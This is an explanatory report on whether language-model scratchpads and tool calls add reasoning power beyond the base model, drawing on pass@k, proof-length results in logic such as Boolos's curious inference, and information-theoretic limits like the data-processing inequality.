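# Whether Scratchpad Reasoning and Tool Calls Yield Conclusions a Base Model Could Not Derive

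## The question, the baselines and the basic terms

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer a question immediately, or it can first write out intermediate working or send requests to other programs, such as a calculator, a search engine or a proof checker, and read the results. With these extra steps, models correctly answer many questions that they get wrong when they have to answer immediately.

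When a model reaches a conclusion using a scratchpad or tools, people often infer that the "base model" could not have derived it. But researchers use "base model" for several different things, and "could not" can mean anything from a mathematical impossibility to a run of bad luck. The same result can support the claim on one reading and refute it on another, so this section defines the terms before the report turns to the evidence.

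### One pass through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, components called attention heads in each layer find which other words are relevant to each word, and a feedforward network then does the heavy arithmetic for all the words at once. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A sampling rule picks one token, the software appends it to the input, and the process starts again. One such run, from input to next token, is called a forward pass.

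Engineers choose the number of layers before training, and training then fits the weights of each layer. *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that the largest current models have around 100 layers. A hard question goes through the same layers as an easy one. A longer question gives each layer more to do in parallel but adds no layers. This caps the serial depth of a single pass, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this limit was part of why the models of that time could write programs but could not reliably add long numbers.

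Some newer designs are looped transformers, which send their intermediate numbers through the same layers more than once before emitting a token. This raises the limit on serial depth but does not remove it. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes one small model that runs 22 layers twice and another that runs 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that OpenAI uses looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Raschka thinks this is likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it, and he quotes the company's chief scientist as putting Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

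### One sum, three ways

The value of (47 × 86 + 39) × 12 is 48,972. Calculating it takes three operations, and the second and third each need the result of the one before.

Suppose first that the model must answer directly. It needs a few tokens to write a five-digit number, but it has to get the leading digits right before it has written anything else, so it must do most of the computation in one forward pass.

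The model can instead write "47 × 86 = 4042", then "4042 + 39 = 4081", then "4081 × 12 = 48972". Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can read 4042 instead of computing it. Ten tokens through 100 layers allow a chain of up to about 1,000 layer-steps, although only the identity of the token just chosen passes from the top of the network back to the bottom. Nye and colleagues used the name "scratchpad" for the intermediate tokens a model produces before its final answer, which are also called a chain of thought. Some authors distinguish the two terms. For example, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "scratchpad" for a workspace whose entries later steps store and reuse. Both use the same mechanism, since the model reads back its own text.

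The remaining way is a tool call, in which the model writes a one-line Python program containing the expression. The software around the model, called a harness, runs the program and pastes the result into the model's text, where the next forward pass processes it like any other input. Raschka describes the same loop for models that operate a computer, where the model outputs a mouse click or a key press, the harness carries it out, and the model receives a new screenshot. For the sum, the network translated the problem into code and copied the result without doing any of the multiplication itself.

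This report distinguishes three kinds of tools. A computing tool, such as a code interpreter, returns output determined entirely by the request and the tool's own program, so it adds no information about the world. An information tool, such as a search engine, a laboratory instrument or a person who answers questions, does add such information. A checker, such as a proof assistant or a test suite, accepts or rejects a proposed answer. One product can be more than one kind of tool. For example, a code interpreter with internet access is also an information tool.

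An early experiment shows how much written steps can matter and how hard it is to isolate their effect. Nye and colleagues took pretrained networks of 2 million to 1 billion parameters and trained them further on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. One group was trained to give only the answers, and the other to write out the schoolbook method in a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, this meant adding 9 and 7, recording 6 and a carry of 1, and moving to the next column. Even the largest answers-only network failed to learn the task, while scratchpad networks above a certain size learned it. On sums of nine and ten digits, the answers-only group failed completely, and the scratchpad group did better as the networks grew. But the scratchpad group had also received the algorithm in its training data, so part of the gain may come from better instruction. Written steps also don't always help. The same team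 trained a 137-billion-parameter model to predict the output of real Python programs from only 1,122 examples, and it got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without.

### Three baselines

A company might release a model after reasoning training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for answers a program can check. If that model writes the three lines above and arrives at 48,972, has it reached a conclusion that the base model could not?

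The baseline here is the unaided model, meaning the same weights made to answer directly, with no scratchpad and no tools. If the unaided model wrongly answers 48,612, the correct answer reached with a scratchpad is new against this baseline, and the extra serial steps in the scratchpad are a plausible reason.

A tougher comparison is to sample the unaided model many times, say 1,000. A correct answer among the samples proves little by itself, because 1,000 random guesses among the 90,000 five-digit numbers would include the right one about 1% of the time. Correct answers suggest some calculation only if they appear more often than chance would produce.

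Another baseline is the pretrained model with its own scratchpad. This earlier checkpoint has learned to predict text but has had no reasoning training. If it is shown two worked sums, it may well write the same three lines, because ordinary text contains so much worked arithmetic. In that case, the released model's correct answer is a gain over the unaided model but not over the pretrained one.

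In one experiment, Nye and colleagues asked a 137-billion-parameter pretrained model to evaluate polynomials, with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. It got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% right when it wrote out each term first. The improvement is new relative to the unaided model but not relative to the pretrained model with a scratchpad, because that is the system that produced it.

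The unaided baseline depends partly on how the model is tested. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler tokens, such as a meaningless run of numbers, came before the answer. Anyone who reports a gain over "the model without reasoning" should therefore say what, if anything, came between the question and the answer.

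What a paper calls a "base model" may also not be a pretrained model in the sense used here. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studies what reasoning training adds, and the base model in its main comparison is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. As its name indicates, that model had already learned from the output of a reasoning model. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, with no outside tools, the further-trained model solved 96% in one attempt, while this baseline solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them. Whether the training produced something new on these puzzles therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed.

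### What "could not" may mean

In the strictest sense, a base model could not derive an answer if its architecture rules it out, meaning that no setting of the weights would give correct answers in one pass. Theorists have proved this for certain families of problems, which they sort into complexity classes by the resources that a solution needs. Quanta Magazine reports a caveat from the computer scientist Daniel Hsu that the proofs exclude only perfect performance in all cases, so a network may still handle special cases well. This sense can therefore apply only to an unbounded family of problems, such as all sums of the form (47 × 86 + 39) × 12, because someone could always train a network to memorise that this particular sum is 48,972.

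Far more often, suitable weights exist but training did not produce them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested a 12-billion-parameter GPT model on 164 hand-written programming problems. It solved none with one sample per problem. Codex, a GPT model of the same size further trained on public code, solved 28.8%. The original model failed because of its training, so its score doesn't show what such a network can compute.

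A third kind of failure is running out of tokens. In the Python experiments of Nye and colleagues, the model could generate at most 512 tokens. Only 212 of the 500 test tasks had a step-by-step trace short enough to fit, and the team scored the model on those alone. The model could not have written a full trace for the other 288, however good it was.

A missing fact is a different problem. If the 39 in the sum were replaced with "the number of letters that came to this address today", no number of layers or scratchpad tokens would supply it. The number would have to come from the prompt or an information tool, and without it the model could at best make a well-informed guess.

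That leaves answers that are merely too improbable, and this sense causes the most trouble.

### Why "could not" needs a threshold

The last operation in a forward pass is the softmax. It raises e to the power of each token's score and divides each result by their total, so the resulting probabilities add up to one. Because e to any finite power is greater than zero, every token gets a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so every finite text also gets a probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues point out. In this literal sense, any language model could write a proof of any provable theorem, and could also write every false proof of the same length.

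Suppose a particular argument is 1,000 tokens long and the model gives its tokens a geometric average probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole text is then 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Drawing a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would have given roughly one chance in 10¹⁹ of producing it.

Almost any particular text of 1,000 tokens is about that improbable, though, including the ones the model actually writes. A correct answer usually has an enormous number of possible wordings, so their combined probability is what matters. Wu and colleagues therefore define a question's success probability as the chance that one sampled response passes verification, and they call the question accessible if that chance exceeds a threshold, ε. They compute it under the sampling rule actually in use, which matters because many rules cut off unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues, for instance,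 sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Under such a rule, some texts have a probability of zero.

Under the threshold, whether a model "could not" derive a conclusion depends on the number of samples allowed. If each sample succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When s is one in a thousand, 100 samples have about a 10% chance of including a correct answer, and 3,000 samples have about a 95% chance. Failures are therefore weak evidence that the model could not derive the answer. If 2,048 samples all fail, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that s is below about 0.15%.

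The standard measure of all this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, pass@3 comes to 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

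Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100, with no change to its weights. One of the problems had a success probability of 0.005 per attempt, so a single attempt would almost always fail, but 100 attempts would solve it 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle that picks out the correct sample. They measured the effect of this assumption on a version of Codex with extra training. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7% of problems. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the sample it rated most probable was used, and 77.5% when unit tests selected the sample. Most of the improvement depended on the checker, so a high pass@k shows that correct answers are among the model's samples, but not that the model can identify them. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also requires independent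 samples from the same prompt. A system that reads its last error message before the next attempt does not meet that condition.

### The questions to ask, in order

1. Which baseline? The unaided model, many samples from it, and the pretrained model with its own scratchpad can give three different verdicts on the same answer. The exact checkpoint, prompt and sampling rule belong to the description.
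2. Which budget? Count attempts, tokens and tool calls on both sides. One long attempt against one short attempt is a comparison of budgets as well as of methods.
3. Did information enter from outside? Search results are the obvious case. Worked examples in the prompt and the verdicts of a checker count too.
4. Does the task exceed one pass? If the unaided model already gets the answer, the scratchpad was not necessary for it.
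5. Do the written steps matter? Alter or delete them and see whether the answer changes. If filler tokens give the same gain, the content of the steps did not produce it.
6. Could the pretrained model already do it? Give it a scratchpad and the same budget, and count how often it succeeds.

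## What an added axiom, definition or oracle can contribute in logic

Logicians studied a more precise version of this question long before language models. They start with a fixed set of assumptions and rules, add a definition, an axiom or a device that answers questions, and prove exactly which new conclusions follow. Some additions make new conclusions derivable, while others only make the derivations of already derivable conclusions far shorter.

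### Definitions that add no theorems

A formal theory consists of a language, a list of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction. Its language is first-order, meaning that "every" and "some" range over numbers but not over sets of numbers.

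An enlarged theory is a conservative extension of the old one if it has no new theorems in the old language, though it may have many that use new vocabulary.

PA has no symbol for "prime", for example, but anyone can add one with a defining axiom:

Prime(x) if and only if x > 1 and, for all y and z, if y × z = x then y = 1 or z = 1.

Suppose someone uses the definition to prove that every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor. We can replace each occurrence of "Prime" in the proof with the right-hand side of the definition. The defining axiom then becomes "A if and only if A", which is true by logic alone, and every other step still follows from the ones before it. The result is a proof in PA of a longer sentence about multiplication. Logicians call PA plus such a definition an extension by definitions, and the same substitution shows that every extension of this kind is conservative.

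Writing out definitions in full can produce very long formulas when the definitions build on one another. If each of ten further definitions uses the previous one twice, unfolding the last produces 1,024 copies of the original. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlak, 1998) describes a trick that often avoids this by rewriting each definition so that the previous one occurs only once. It lists as an open problem whether proofs in propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "every", can always be kept to a moderate length without abbreviations. Removing abbreviations from these proofs leaves the number of steps the same but can make each line much longer.

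### What it costs to remove lemmas

A lemma is a statement that a mathematician proves once and then cites. In the sequent calculus, which Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935, the cut rule allows a proof to use lemmas. If some assumptions prove P, and the same assumptions together with P prove C, then the assumptions alone prove C. Gentzen showed that anything provable with this rule in pure first-order logic is also provable without it. The procedure for removing the rule from a proof is called cut elimination, and the LessWrong post *how to eliminate cut* describes it as the automated removal of lemmas.

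Lemmas add no theorems, but removing them can make a proof far longer. Without a general lemma, a proof must repeat the lemma's argument for each case where it was cited, and that argument may itself have relied on other lemmas. According to Pudlak, no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the growth. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss 2012) showed that the growth can be a stack of exponentials about as high as the nesting depth of the most deeply nested formula in the original proof.

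The function that describes such stacks starts at 1, and each later value is 2 raised to the previous one. Its first five values are 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth has 19,729 digits.

The philosopher George Boolos thought this ruled out lemma-free systems as a model of human reasoning. He argued that nobody can carry on sustained ordinary reasoning in a system that does not let them appeal to earlier conclusions. The mailing-list post *Explosion and Cut Required* quotes the passage.

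### The same theorems with much shorter proofs

Kurt Gödel announced the first general result of this kind in 1936. It compares levels of arithmetic, where second-order arithmetic adds sets of numbers to PA, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. As Ketland (2005) reports the theorem in *Some more curious inferences*, for any computable function g, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many sentences whose shortest proof at one level is longer than g(n), where n is the length of the same sentence's shortest proof at the next level up. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of this claim for length counted in steps.

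A self-referential sentence shows how an added axiom can shorten a proof. If PA is consistent, the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols" is true. A shorter proof would make the sentence false, and a direct calculation within PA would confirm that the proof existed and so refute the sentence. PA would then prove both the sentence and its negation. The sentence is also provable in PA, by checking that no shorter string of symbols is a proof of it. The argument given here for the sentence is only a few lines long because it assumes that PA is consistent.

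Gödel's higher levels prove new theorems about numbers and also give shorter proofs of old ones. The theory ACA₀ gives shorter proofs but no new theorems about numbers. It extends PA with sets of numbers, but only guarantees a set for each property that the language of PA can already express, and every arithmetical theorem of ACA₀ is also a theorem of PA. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, cite a result of Pudlak's that proofs in ACA₀ can be shorter than those in PA by a tower of exponentials, the same scale as the speedup from lemmas.

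For example, let A(n) be the statement that arithmetic is consistent when induction applies only to formulas with at most n alternations of "every" and "some". Each of these statements is provable in PA. According to the logician Harvey Friedman, any PA proof of A(n) is at least n bits long. Solovay (2002), in *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc*, corrected Friedman's figure for ACA₀. He wrote that if n is an exponential tower of k twos, ACA₀ has a proof of A(n) whose length is at most a constant times k². For k = 5, that is at most 25 times the constant, compared with at least 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ bits in PA. Solovay described his bounds as unpublished, so these figures depend on his statement alone.

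Changing a theory's axioms can shorten proofs even when the theorems stay the same. Pakhomov and Daoud compare two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no general multiplication. One set includes induction, and the other replaces it with a separate axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves a remainder between 0 and p − 1 on division by p. Both yield every true sentence in the language.

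With induction, the claim that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by any number up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ has a proof whose length is polynomial in n. Without induction, any proof must use at least one axiom longer than 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1) symbols, which is over two billion symbols for n = 5.

It is less clear how often ordinary mathematics benefits this much. Pudlak noted in 1998 that logicians could prove large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems.

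### Boolos's curious inference

Boolos published a more down-to-earth example in 1987, in a paper titled "A Curious Inference". It has five premises, where s(x) is the successor of x:

1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s(1).
2. For every x, f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))).
3. For every n and x, f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)).
4. D(1).
5. For every x, if D(x) then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 stands for s(s(s(s(1)))). This looks obvious if D means "is a positive whole number", because the first three premises define a function whose values are whole numbers, and the last two make D true of every whole number.

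The obvious first-order derivation starts from D(1) and applies premise 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). But f grows very fast. Under the premises, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is an exponential tower of x twos. f(4, 4) is then a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. According to Ketland, Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard first-order system needs at least f(4, 4) symbols. Such a derivation exists as a mathematical object, but it is too long to write out in the physical universe.

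The short proof uses second-order logic, which can talk about sets. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, along with any x, also contains s(x). Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof then has four stages:

1. If y is in N, so is f(1, y). This follows from premises 1 and 2, because the y for which f(1, y) is in N form an inductive set.
2. If applying f(x, ·) never leads out of N, then applying f(s(x), ·) never does either. Premise 3 reduces each new value to f(x, ·) applied to something already in N.
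3. Four uses of stage 2 go from f(1, ·) to f(5, ·), so f(5, 5) is in N.
4. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set. So D holds of everything in N, including f(5, 5).

Ketland says the full proof takes less than a page. *Boolos Curious Inference*, a formalisation for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, splits the proof into fourteen lemmas, each of which the program verified quickly. First-order lemmas can't achieve the same thing. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the necessary lemma quantifies over properties, so first-order logic cannot express it.

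Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, tested automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, on the same inference. The provers worked in higher-order logic, so a short proof was available to them in principle, but they could not find it from the premises and conclusion alone. After the team supplied definitions of "inductive" and of "f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set", several provers found a short proof, including the lemmas. When the team instead supplied a single statement that the second notion exists, the prover E finished in a few milliseconds.

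By the argument about "prime", these definitions added no theorems, but they let the provers succeed where they had failed before, with the same rules of inference. The definitions came from people who knew Boolos's proof, so they also gave the provers a large hint about where to look. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still rates the provers' own methods for inventing such definitions as far too weak in general.

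Ketland gives an everyday version. If 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. A proof that uses numbers and functions takes a few lines. Ketland estimates that the shortest first-order derivation using only "person", "house" and "lives in" would probably have more than 100 million symbols.

### Axioms that do add theorems

The language of PA refers only to numbers, but Gödel showed how to code each proof as a number. The statement "no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians write it Con(PA) because it expresses that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that, if PA is consistent, Con(PA) is not provable in PA. Adding it as an axiom then gives at least one new theorem in the old language, so the extension is not conservative.

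Adding Con(PA) as an axiom also shortens proofs of some statements that PA can already prove. For each particular n, PA can prove that it contains no contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols, where f can be any of a wide range of fast-growing functions. Pudlak shows that this proof must be longer than some fixed positive power of f(n). With Con(PA), the proof grows only in proportion to the number of digits in n, because if PA contains no contradictions, it contains none shorter than f(n) symbols.

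A new theorem need not be true, however. If PA is consistent, then PA plus the denial of Con(PA) is also consistent, and its new theorems include the false statement that PA is inconsistent. Correct inference from a false axiom can produce false theorems, so trusting the new theorems requires an independent reason to believe the axiom.

Adding a theory's true consistency statement as an axiom produces a larger theory that cannot prove its own consistency either. In his 1938 dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (published in 1939), Turing studied what happens when logicians repeat this kind of step indefinitely.

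In the same dissertation, Turing also imagined "some unspecified means of solving number theoretic problems", which he called an oracle. He used "number-theoretic problem" to mean a question such as whether a given simple function equals zero for infinitely many numbers. An oracle machine works like an ordinary computer except in one special state, where it submits a problem to the oracle and then enters one of two further states depending on the answer.

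Turing had already shown that no ordinary machine can decide, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. This is a number-theoretic problem in his sense, so an oracle machine can decide it. He concluded that the oracle "cannot be a machine".

Turing proved that oracle machines also have limits by applying his earlier argument to them. Suppose an oracle machine could identify all the oracle machines that print digits forever. It could then list them and build another, whose nth digit is 1 minus the nth digit of the nth machine on the list. The new machine also prints forever, so it must be on the list, say in place k. Its kth digit would then have to equal 1 minus itself, which is impossible for a 0 or 1.

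### A rough map to language models

A model's written steps resemble lemmas and definitions. In the sum (47 × 86 + 39) × 12 from the previous section, the model works out "47 × 86 = 4042" once and writes it down, so later passes can read it. Pudlak distinguishes proofs written as lists, where later steps can reuse any line, from proofs written as trees, where every use needs its own copy. A straightforward conversion from list to tree makes the proof exponentially longer. He compares the memory a proof needs to the size of a blackboard on which each lemma stays until its last use, and a model's scratchpad is also limited in size.

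A computing tool resembles a shortcut like ACA₀. The answer 48,972 follows from the expression and the rules of arithmetic, whether the model or Python computes it. A proof assistant's verdict likewise follows from the finished proof and the rules for checking it.

An information tool is closer to a new axiom, because it supplies a premise, such as the number of letters that arrived today. If the tool returns 38 when 39 letters arrived, that premise is like a false axiom, and the model can reason perfectly from it to a new conclusion that is wrong.

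None of these tools is an oracle in Turing's sense, a device that settles every case of a problem no program can solve. A code interpreter only runs programs, and a search engine returns particular facts.

### Where the map fails

Logicians usually treat a theory as including everything that follows from its axioms, but a language model can fail to reach conclusions that follow from its input. In the polynomial test by Nye and colleagues, each question contained everything a perfect reasoner would need to work out the answer without a scratchpad, yet the pretrained model did much better when it wrote out each term first.

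Even when it wrote out its working, the model got about four in five answers wrong. In logic, a lemma comes with a proof, and adding a premise never invalidates an existing theorem. A line in a scratchpad has no such guarantee, and the model processes a false line in later passes the same way as a true one. Extra steps can even accompany worse results, as they did in the same team's Python test.

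Models are also inconsistent. Pass@k can rise with k only if the model gets some question right in some samples and wrong in others. If the question has a single answer, those samples contradict each other. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose we accept both "the sum is 48,972" and "the sum is not 48,972". The first statement implies that either the sum is 48,972 or the Riemann hypothesis is true. The second statement rules out the sum being 48,972, so the Riemann hypothesis must be true, and the same argument with the hypothesis replaced by its negation proves that it is false.

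So if we count a conclusion as derivable by the base model whenever it follows from things the model would assert, every conclusion is derivable. This baseline rules nothing out, like the one in the previous section, where every text had positive probability.

One could repair it by keeping only a consistent core, such as the axioms of PA, which a model may be able to recite without error. That excludes false theorems, provided the axioms are true, but it still counts every theorem of PA as within the base model's reach, including those whose shortest proof is too long to fit in the universe. Ketland raises a similar objection in philosophy, against people who deny that numbers and sets exist. He argues that even if mathematics added no new conclusions about ordinary objects, the proofs without it would be practically impossible, so knowing that such proofs exist would not help.

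The analogy with logic also fits better if only proofs accepted by a proof assistant count, because every accepted conclusion is then a theorem of the assistant's logic, however erratic the model that wrote the proof. The model may still be inconsistent, but the question becomes whether the base model's search would have found an acceptable proof within the same budget. The provers that Benzmüller and colleagues tested are the closest match in logic, since their success depended on one well-chosen definition.

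Logic suggests a way to sort claims about what scratchpads and tools add. If a conclusion follows from the prompt and from things the base model reliably gets right, the scratchpad or tool shortened the derivation. If it does not follow, a premise came from somewhere else, and someone should find it and check that it is true. Even when the derivation was only shortened, it can still be accurate to say the base model "could not" reach the conclusion, as long as the claim specifies a budget. But the comparison with logic is an analogy, and the theorems about proof length do not give the number of tokens a scratchpad or tool saves a neural network.

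## What processing can and cannot add to information

The previous section distinguished between conclusions that follow from what a model already has and conclusions that need a new premise. Information theory measures this difference in bits. One of its basic theorems limits what a scratchpad can add, but the limit is much narrower than it seems, and it still allows a model to gain something from its own text.

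### The data-processing inequality

The entropy of an unknown quantity Y, written H(Y), is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room, and the prompt contains a report from a witness who is right 90% of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. Even if the model writes ten thousand words about the witness, or answers a hundred times and takes a majority vote, its output cannot carry more than 0.53 bits about the toss, because its only other inputs are its weights and random numbers, and neither has any connection to the coin.

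In general, let Y be the true answer, X the prompt, W the weights, R the random numbers used in sampling and S the text that the model writes. S is a function of X, W and R, and a function cannot carry more information about Y than its inputs do. So

I(S;Y) ≤ I(X,W,R;Y) = I(X,W;Y) + I(R;Y | X,W) = I(X,W;Y)

The middle term is zero because the random numbers are independent of the answer. The result is the data-processing inequality, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives for both deterministic and probabilistic processing. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) proves a version for text from a language model of any size or architecture.

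*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the data processing inequality to systems in which each round of text depends only on the round before. Without outside input, information about the quantity of interest can fall from one round to the next but cannot rise. Majority voting is a common way to lose information, because it reduces all the reasoning to a tally.

Majumdar turns the inequality into a ceiling on reliability, I(X;Y)/H(Y), which is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the prompt can resolve. Retrieved documents can raise this ceiling. Majumdar says calculators and code interpreters can too, but this doesn't fit the paper's own theorem, under which extra context raises the ceiling only if it adds information about the answer that the prompt lacks. If the prompt already contains the whole sum, a calculator's output adds no such information. The paper classes arithmetic,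 formal proofs and fully specified programming tasks as having a ceiling of 100% from the start, so the inequality doesn't limit reliability on the tasks where scratchpads are most common.

### The counterpart for Kolmogorov complexity

Mutual information requires probabilities, which a single proof or number does not have. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is instead the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The first million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can compute them. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the matching limit for any computable function f:

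K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The constant c does not depend on x. For a language model, x consists of the prompt, the weights and the random seed, and f is the software that runs the network. Sampling software normally uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The seed therefore adds very little information, and the prompt, weights, seed and software together determine the scratchpad before the model writes it.

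This bound is very loose in practice. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, take up 112 billion bits. An answer of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes up about 17,000 bits. Unless the weights are extremely compressible, the bound allows every possible answer of that length.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how hard a proof is to find. For any provable statement, a short program can go through all strings in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves the statement. The complexity of this proof therefore exceeds that of the statement by at most a constant, even if mathematicians needed three centuries to find one. The same bound holds for the impossibly long first-order derivation of Boolos's inference.

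### The factors of 8051

8051 is the product of 83 and 97. Both are prime, so no other pair of primes has this product. The conditional entropy of the prime factors given 8051 is therefore zero, although most people could not name them just by looking at the number.

Someone given the number 8051 can find its prime factors with a little work. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, succeeds at the 23rd attempt. A quicker method starts from the next square above 8051, which is 90², or 8100. The difference is 49, or 7², so 8051 is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Both methods use only information already in the number.

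Suppose the factors are a random pair of different primes below 100. There are 300 such pairs, so identifying one takes 8.2 bits, all of which the product contains. If the unaided model ignores the product and guesses, its answer contains no information about the factors. If the same model works through the divisions correctly in a scratchpad, its answer contains all 8.2 bits. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits the scratchpad to the information in the prompt and the weights. The inequality does not limit the scratchpad to the information in the direct answer, because the model does not compute the scratchpad from that answer. Compared with the unaided model's answer, a scratchpad can therefore add as much information as the prompt and weights contain.

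A prompt can fully determine an answer even when nobody knows a practical way to compute it. A laptop can multiply two random 1,024-bit primes in a fraction of a second, and the 2,048-bit product determines both primes. But no known method could recover them from the product on existing computers in any useful time. Trial division would have more than 10³⁰⁵ primes to try, and even much better methods are far too slow. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but finding one would not add information about the factors, because their entropy given the product is already zero.

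Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe conservation theorems of this kind as ceilings. They argue that, with finite resources, different representations and search procedures make different parts of the same information accessible, even though their paper is generally sceptical about self-improving language models.

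### How a deduction can be informative

Philosophers met the same problem earlier. In the 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed that the information in a statement consists of the possibilities it excludes. A valid conclusion excludes only possibilities that its premises already exclude, so on this account mathematical proofs yield no new information. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

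Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Depth information counts only consistent possibilities, and deduction never increases it. Surface information also counts possibilities that have not yet been shown to be contradictory, and deduction increases it by showing that some of them are. The distinction matters because first-order logic has no general procedure for finding all the hidden contradictions.

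On Hintikka's account, though, inferences in propositional logic still add nothing. Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected to this in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009), because nobody knows a fast method for deciding what follows even in propositional logic. They proposed grading inferences by how much "virtual information" they need, meaning assumptions that a reasoner makes temporarily. To get from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C" to C, we have to suppose A and derive C, then suppose B and derive C again. Harder inferences require nesting such suppositions. For any fixed depth of nesting, the time a program needs to decide which inferences are available is polynomial in the length of the premises. Whether an inference is informative then depends on the depth a reasoner can manage.

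### V-information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) defines a measure of how much information an observer with limited computing power can use. In its motivating example, encrypted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but an analyst who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

They replace the ideal observer with a set V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f in V takes an input, which may be empty, and gives probabilities for the possible values of Y. The conditional V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log f(Y|X) that the predictors in V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity when they receive the empty input. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out, the V-information from X to Y is then

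I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted V, processing can raise it.

For example, suppose we toss two fair coins, and let Y be 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. The two results determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is one bit. Now let V be the predictors of logistic regression, which give each coin a weight, add up the weighted results and turn the sum into a probability. No choice of weights does better than always answering 50%, so the V-information is zero. If someone compares the coins and writes the value of Y next to the results, a predictor in V can read it off, and the V-information rises to one bit while the mutual information stays the same.

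Writing "83 × 97" after 8051 has the same effect for any observer that can copy two numbers but cannot factor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a similar point about the numbers inside a network, which may encode a fact in a form too tangled for a later component to use. Unlike mutual information, the measure also depends on direction. Two primes can reveal a lot about their product to an observer even if the product reveals nothing about the primes to that same observer.

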